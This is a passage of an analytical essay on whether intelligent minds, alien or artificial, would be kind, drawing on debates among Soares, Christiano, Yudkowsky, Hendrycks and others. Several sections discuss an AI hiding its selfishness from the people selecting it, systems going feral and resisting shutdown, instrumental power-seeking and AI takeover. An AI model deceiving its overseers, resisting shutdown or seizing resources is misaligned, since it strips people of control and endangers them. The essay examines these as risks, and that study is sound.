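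The idea that clever mammals extended an old maternal concern to other adults connects intelligence with kindness. But it relies on a historical fact about early mammals, so by Mariscal's rule it applies only to species with a similar history. Current theory gives fairly good reasons to expect intelligent species elsewhere to cooperate, but much weaker reasons to expect them to care about one another.

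The philosopher of science Carol Cleland is more doubtful about how much we can learn from one example. In *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?* (2013), she asks us to imagine a scientist who has to work out the essential features of mammals by studying only zebras. The scientist might decide that mammals have stripes and hooves, and might disregard mammary glands because only the females have them.

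Mariscal replies that the scientist could learn more than this suggests. A good biologist would find it fascinating that half the animals had one set of traits and half had another. She could also infer from a zebra's eyes and teeth what sort of environment it lived in, and expect similar adaptations in similar creatures elsewhere. He adds that "mammal" is an unfair choice of category, because only common descent unites the group. Some facts about life on Earth also have explanations that extend beyond Earth. For example, big predators are rare because energy is lost at each step of the food chain, which should be true anywhere.

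His reply works well for features that we can explain from general principles, such as eyes. But we don't know whether prosocial drives are like that or are particular to certain lineages, like a zebra's stripes. A scientist who could study only zebras would find that all the clever ones had stripes, and could easily make the mistake of concluding that intelligent animals in general have them.

### Looking for a second sample

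In *The Quest for a Universal Theory of Life* (2019), Cleland agrees with Mariscal that it is too early to abandon universal biology, and warns that giving up could guarantee failure. She worries that biologists have built their theories on plants and animals, which are rarer than microbes and evolved later, and so are a poor sample even of life on Earth. She recommends starting from microbes. People who study minds can't follow this advice, because the animals they need to study are among the least typical organisms on Earth.

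She argues that biology most needs an example of life with a separate origin. She considers whether scientists could create one artificially and concludes that artificial life depends too closely on ideas taken from life on Earth to reveal much about truly different forms.

AI systems trained on human writing are not an independent second sample, for a similar reason. They learn from text written by the species whose kindness is in question, and developers often train them further to be helpful. If such a system seems considerate, it may have learned this from us, so it can't count as a separate case of intelligence and prosocial drives appearing together.

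Cleland places more hope in finding microbes on another world, or overlooked descendants of a second origin of life on Earth. Such microbes would have no minds in the relevant sense, so finding them wouldn't directly test the coupling claim. But it could give biologists a first idea of how much biospheres differ, for instance, in whether cells that share genes help one another, as many microbes on Earth do.

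## The debate over whether other minds would be kind

Nobody has found life beyond Earth, so people who disagree about other minds mostly argue about why humans became kind and whether the same thing would happen elsewhere. Some of the most detailed arguments come from AI researchers who wanted to know whether a trained machine would care about people, but much of what they wrote also applies to minds that evolve.

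### Other ways to do what kindness does

Nate Soares wrote *Niceness is unnatural* against a hopeful view of how minds grow up. On that view, real concern for others pays, because people can often tell when someone is only pretending to care, and pretenders do worse as a result. Any young mind that had to get along with others might therefore come to care about them. Soares rejects this for four reasons:

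1. Kindness did useful work for our ancestors, but a mind could do the same work in many other ways.
2. Human kindness has many details, which depended on our ancestors' circumstances and on how our brains work. If the details came out differently, we probably wouldn't recognise the result as kindness.
3. Empathy seems to depend on quirks of the human brain, and a different sort of mind could respond to the same rewards very differently.
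4. A mind that notices conflicts among its own motives and resolves them may discard its kindness in the process.

If kindness has substitutes, even a species that needed cooperation as much as our ancestors did might never become kind. Soares presumes that kindness helped our ancestors have more children by making it easier to form alliances and earn trust. But a long record of honesty also earns trust, just as a bank will lend to someone because of their credit record without needing to be fond of them. A mind that others can inspect earns trust too. Two agents could even merge into one, and then neither would have to worry about betrayal.

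Some of these substitutes suit machines better than animals. One program may be able to read another's code, but an elephant can't inspect another elephant's brain or merge with another elephant. An evolved species would probably have to rely on reputation, which requires memory and repeated contact. Evolved species may therefore have fewer alternatives to kindness than machines do.

The details Soares has in mind include how far people adopt someone else's aims, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Power corrupts humans, and he imagines an alien mind corrupted in a slightly different way by a slightly different kind of power, so that its partners don't see the betrayal coming.

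Soares agrees with Sutskever that people model others with the machinery they use to model themselves, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about empathy. Reusing that machinery works because humans are so alike. If you imagine a friend's burnt hand, your brain represents it in much the same form as a burn of your own, so it can hurt you too. A machine might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or it might split pain's functions among several parts. Its model of a person would then have little in common with its model of itself. If both men are right about how human empathy works, intelligent aliens might well feel for one another but have little feeling for us.

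Soares illustrates how reflection could remove kindness by describing someone who enjoys mocking political opponents but has a slight doubt about it. On reflection, the person can side with the doubt, even though the pleasure is much stronger. An AI might similarly notice that it is kind only when there is a person in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to distant people or by ceasing to be kind at all.

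One reader replied that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, would try to avoid changes that destroyed this value. This seems right, and it applies Dung's point about the football supporter to a good goal instead of a bad one. But there would still be a dangerous period in which a mind has acquired some kindness but doesn't yet endorse it.

Soares also has an analogy for the problem of generalising from known minds. Someone who knew only about animals might expect every powerful machine to be squishy and most to taste good when cooked. The mistake is obvious to us because we know why horses are edible and why a tractor doesn't have to be. We understand the causes of kindness much less well, so although the analogy shows that this sort of inference can fail, it doesn't show that the inference about kindness fails.

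### Natural or merely contingent

Another reader objected to the title, arguing that niceness is natural because it occurs often and reliably in nature, and that "Niceness is contingent" would have been more accurate. The reader who defended altruism under reflection agreed that niceness won't arise by default, but argued that it does have an "attractor basin", a range of starting points from which a mind would settle into it.

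A trait can be contingent on particular conditions and still be common. The helpful animals on different branches of the evolutionary tree suggest that niceness is fairly common where evolution produces parents who look after their young. They provide little evidence about minds without that background, which were Soares's main concern, so he and the reader who disliked his title may disagree less than they seem to.

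Soares is in fact more hopeful about aliens than about machines. He expects aliens to have more in common with us than an AI would, because evolution is a more similar process to the one that made us. But he thinks that their kindness to outsiders depends on how often three conditions occur together in the history of an intelligent species:

- Success depended on cooperating with more than close relatives.
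- Individuals were too stupid to calculate whether each act of help would pay.
- The species developed quickly, so natural selection had no time to shrink its circle of concern again.

The condition about stupidity is a problem for the coupling claim. It implies that broad kindness began as a rule of thumb, useful to animals that couldn't work out exactly whom to help. A species whose ancestors were better at working this out might have become as clever as we are but much less generous. This is a guess about human history, but if it is right, intelligence that develops early makes kindness less likely.

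### Putting a number on kind aliens

The 5% chance people often give for aliens being nice comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mentioned it in August 2023 in a debate with the programmer George Hotz on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Hotz had suggested that if aliens came here, we would be dead. Yudkowsky answered that it would depend on the aliens, and that if he knew nothing else about them he might give them "something like a five percent chance of being nice". He offered the figure in passing and didn't base it on a calculation.

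Miessler (2023) complained in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* that the two men never isolated their disagreements. The number has the same problem because "nice" is ambiguous. The word might or might not describe an alien that is devoted to its friends, honest in trade and indifferent to whether humans survive.

Soares tentatively guesses that many aliens would be grudging trading partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller proportion would be friendly. This fits the evidence from Earth reasonably well, since evolution has produced plenty of cooperation within groups and much less concern for outsiders. But Soares warns that his estimates are rough and unstable, and we can't determine from a single biosphere whether the friendly proportion is nearer 5% or 40%.

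### Would other minds be slightly kind?

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argued with Soares about a much smaller amount of kindness, which he measured as the share of its resources an agent would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources this way, even counting only help for creatures that have no power over us. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of that is about $100 million. A much richer mind could do a great deal for us with the same tiny share of its resources.

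Christiano pointed out that natural selection hardly acts against such a small sacrifice, and that a mind with many varied desires has many chances for one of them to be kind. He therefore found it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than humans, the only such minds anyone has observed.

Christiano also considered the objection that we ask about kindness only because of some peculiarity of our own, like a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Our liking for art, for instance, might be the only reason we would ask whether aliens like it. He replied that kindness is different because any evolved species building powerful machines would want to know whether the machines would be kind to it or kill it.

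This deals with bias in choosing the question, but not with bias in who is able to ask it. If cumulative culture filters out some unkind species, Christiano can still count humans as evidence, but weaker evidence than he suggests.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what to infer from the number of things that made humans kind. Yudkowsky had listed about ten features of human history that contributed to kindness, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others. He thought the length of the list showed that few other minds would end up kind. Christiano thought it suggested the opposite, because if many separate things each make a species somewhat kinder, other species will probably have some of them, or different ones with the same effect.

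Whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right depends on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose there are ten causes, and each is present in half of all intelligent species, independently of the others. If any three are enough to produce some kindness, about 95% of species will have it, but if all ten are necessary, only about 0.1% will. Christiano's reading is more plausible for a slight concern for others, since the features he discussed seem to contribute separately, while Yudkowsky's is more plausible for kindness that closely resembles ours.

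Soares replied that "kindness" covers too many things. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, or satisfy a baby's present desires and never let it grow up. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if we met a young alien species, we would be more inclined to teach it the meaning of friendship than to give it what it wanted. Christiano answered that people who want to help other creatures usually ask them, and try something else if the creatures hate the result.

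Christiano seems to have the stronger argument here. Many kinds of help would fall short of what we would choose on reflection, but most of them would not be as bad as killing everyone. Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with the wrong goals would keep people alive and change them to suit itself, and he thought this argument supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000.

In Soares's restatement, Christiano starts from about a 50% chance of kindness, because we have seen it once, and lets arguments about the peculiarities of humans reduce this to perhaps 10%, but not to 0.1%. Going from 50% to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 against kindness, while going to 0.1% requires 999 to 1. General remarks about human peculiarity could perhaps justify the smaller ratio, but they would have to be remarkably reliable to justify the larger one.

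Both men distinguish trained machines from evolved species. Christiano noted that developers reward AI systems for treating people well and train them to imitate humans, so they might become somewhat kind for reasons that don't apply to evolved species. But he found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives when our ancestors weren't intelligent enough to see exactly when kindness put them at a disadvantage. Training continues as a machine becomes more intelligent, and will eventually remove kindness if it seriously hinders the machine on its training tasks. Although Christiano argued that AI systems might be slightly kind, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

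### Values that need not be kind

Two papers from 2026 argue that intelligence can't be separated from values, which appears to support the coupling claim. Heylighen defines values broadly as systematic preferences. In his view, they evolved together with knowledge because an animal can't pay attention to everything. Values filter for what is relevant, as when hunger makes food stand out or fear makes an animal notice a cracking twig.

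Heylighen thinks an intelligence without such filters would face an impossible search. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, and no computer could examine every possibility in either case. Researchers call this the frame problem, and Heylighen argues that it rules out a mind that judges every action only by whether it leads to one fixed goal.

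This is a good argument that an intelligent mind needs preferences to guide it before it reaches its goal, but those preferences need not be prosocial. A hungry fox can pick out the rustle of a mouse in a field, and caring about mice would not help it do so. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences because they can evaluate which positions are promising, and they are built only to win. Heylighen could fairly reply that chess is a simple environment. A mind in a more complex one would need more varied preferences, but these could all be selfish.

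His own account of evolution supports this reading, because he says natural selection promotes selfishness and leads animals to treat others first as rivals. He expects today's language models to give ethical answers mainly because they learn from text written to be acceptable to readers.

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives a different argument for linking intelligence to goals. A superintelligence that wants paperclips would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake would not have to do either, so the essay expects the rival to win in the long run. As weak evidence that goals broaden as minds grow, the essay offers humans, whose urge to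 explore the next valley has led them to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

The essay denies that its argument leads to human morality, and the argument may even count against kindness. An agent that cares about humans also has to keep track of what a human is as its ideas change and turn down improvements that would harm us. If a burden like that defeats the paperclip maker, it could defeat the kind agent too. Kindness that already exists might instead broaden like the urge to explore, since people have come to care about animals and dead strangers.

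The prediction also depends on competition continuing. One reader pointed out that ants thrive without much intelligence, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few clever ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. The essay takes more seriously the possibility that an agent with a stupid goal wins once and then suppresses every rival, but argues that holding on to power would still demand a lot of intelligence. That may be true, but an agent without rivals could keep an inefficient goal for a very long time, whether that goal was making paperclips or looking after people.

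### The urge to dominate

People also use evolved minds to predict that other minds will be dangerous. Klaes (2010), in *Why Do We Fear Aliens?*, reports Stephen Hawking's view that if life evolved elsewhere as it did here, there is a good chance it is territorial and predatory, like most creatures on Earth. An astrobiologist writing in Air & Space Magazine (*The Science of Aliens, Part I*) expects any advanced alien species to have a social structure, but probably predatory roots as well.

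The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that people should not fear that machines will want to dominate. They said that humans have this desire because of natural selection, and that an AI made another way need not share it, however intelligent it is. Soares reasons the same way about kindness.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin had set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet these conditions because they vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism only in special circumstances, he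 expects the most selfish and power-hungry systems to prevail.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, is what favours selfishness. Companies choose which AI systems to develop and release, so for now the selection of these systems is more like dog breeding than like the blind selection that shaped wolves.

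This doesn't make them safe, as people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Competition might also push companies to release systems they don't understand. Boudry and Friederich point out that competition made flying safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash, though they accept that an AI used for almost everything could fail in ways that regulators would struggle to foresee. They don't stress a further difference, which is that customers can't see an AI's motives the way passengers can see a crash. Customers' choices therefore reward considerate behaviour whatever the motive.

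A cunning AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who was explaining its origin, but it doesn't rule out deception by an AI that became selfish in some other way. They agree with him that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control, natural selection would probably make them fight for dominance and resist being switched off.

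### The same discount for vices and virtues

If the animals on Earth are a poor guide to other minds, that applies to vices as well as virtues. Anyone who dismisses evolved kindness as unrepresentative should dismiss evolved selfishness equally, unless there is an independent reason to treat the two differently.

As an invented example, suppose 80% of clever animals are kind and 80% want to dominate, and that without the animal evidence you would guess 10% for each trait in machines. If you give the animals a tenth of the weight in your estimate and your own guess the rest, you get (0.1 × 80) + (0.9 × 10) = 17% for both traits. Someone who gives the animals nine-tenths of the weight for dominance but only a tenth for kindness gets 73% and 17%, but the gap comes from weighting the same evidence differently. If you had a good independent reason to expect machines to seek power, you could raise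 your starting guess for dominance to 60%, which would bring the estimate to 62% with the same weight on the animals for both traits.

Zador and LeCun pass this test as long as they don't count on machines to be kind by nature, since a machine that lacks an evolved hunger for power also lacks evolved sympathy to restrain it. In an interview recorded between 2016 and 2019, Sutskever warned that if people programmed AI systems badly, natural selection would favour those that put their own survival first. In 2025 he suggested that empathy might emerge in AI. These views are consistent, because the warning is about competition between systems and the suggestion is about how one mind models another.

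Heylighen's view is harder to defend. He thinks machines lack our drive to dominate because evolution didn't shape them, but that they pick up our ethics from what we write. People have also written a great deal about conquest, revenge and palace coups, and machines could learn from that too. He replies that published writing mostly condemns such things, and that human feedback during training rewards helpful answers. These independent reasons may well make kindness more likely, but they don't show that a model learns only our better motives.

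Boudry and Friederich note that looking after yourself and gathering resources help you leave descendants in nearly all circumstances, whereas altruism evolves only in particular ones. Hawking's pessimism about aliens therefore has somewhat better support than a general expectation of kindness to strangers. But evolutionary theory also predicts care for relatives, and self-interested aliens wouldn't necessarily attack visitors from another star.

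### Reasons to seek power

The main reason to expect selfishness from machines, apart from the evidence from animals, is that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to cure a disease can do more if it has money and computers, and can do nothing if someone switches it off. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have argued on these grounds that very different AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The argument doesn't generalise from animals, so discounting the evidence from them doesn't weaken it. Boudry and Friederich deliberately set it aside, and their case against Hendrycks can't refute it.

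Heylighen thinks a machine obsessed with one goal would never gain the power that people fear, because no mind could list every obstacle to its goal and every side effect of removing them. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, along with the side effects of each remedy. Replacing wooden parts with metal ones, for example, would stop the termites but bring more rust.

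That is a good objection to the idea of a perfect planner, but seeking power doesn't require perfect planning. People save money because they can't foresee everything that might go wrong. An AI could likewise gather resources as a precaution, and these would be more useful the harder the future was to predict.

A better answer is that an agent can seek power without being selfish. The director of a famine charity, for example, wants money and influence. We can infer from instrumental convergence what a machine would probably try to get, but not what it would do afterwards. A machine with even the slight kindness that Christiano described might take control of a great deal and still leave people enough to live on.

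Cooperation is also useful for many goals, which is a reason to expect it in other minds that doesn't depend on evidence from animals. Useful habits can also become goals in their own right. Soares thinks this happened to kindness in our ancestors, while *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts it will happen to the pursuit of intelligence. Nobody has shown which useful habits a machine would come to value for their own sake.

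But the instrumental reasons for cooperating and for taking resources stop being equally strong when one side becomes much more powerful. A selfish player has no reason to keep cooperating with a partner that can't punish it, but it can still use more resources. A much more powerful mind would have a reason to take what we need even if it had never evolved a wish to dominate anyone, and we would have to hope that it was at least slightly kind.
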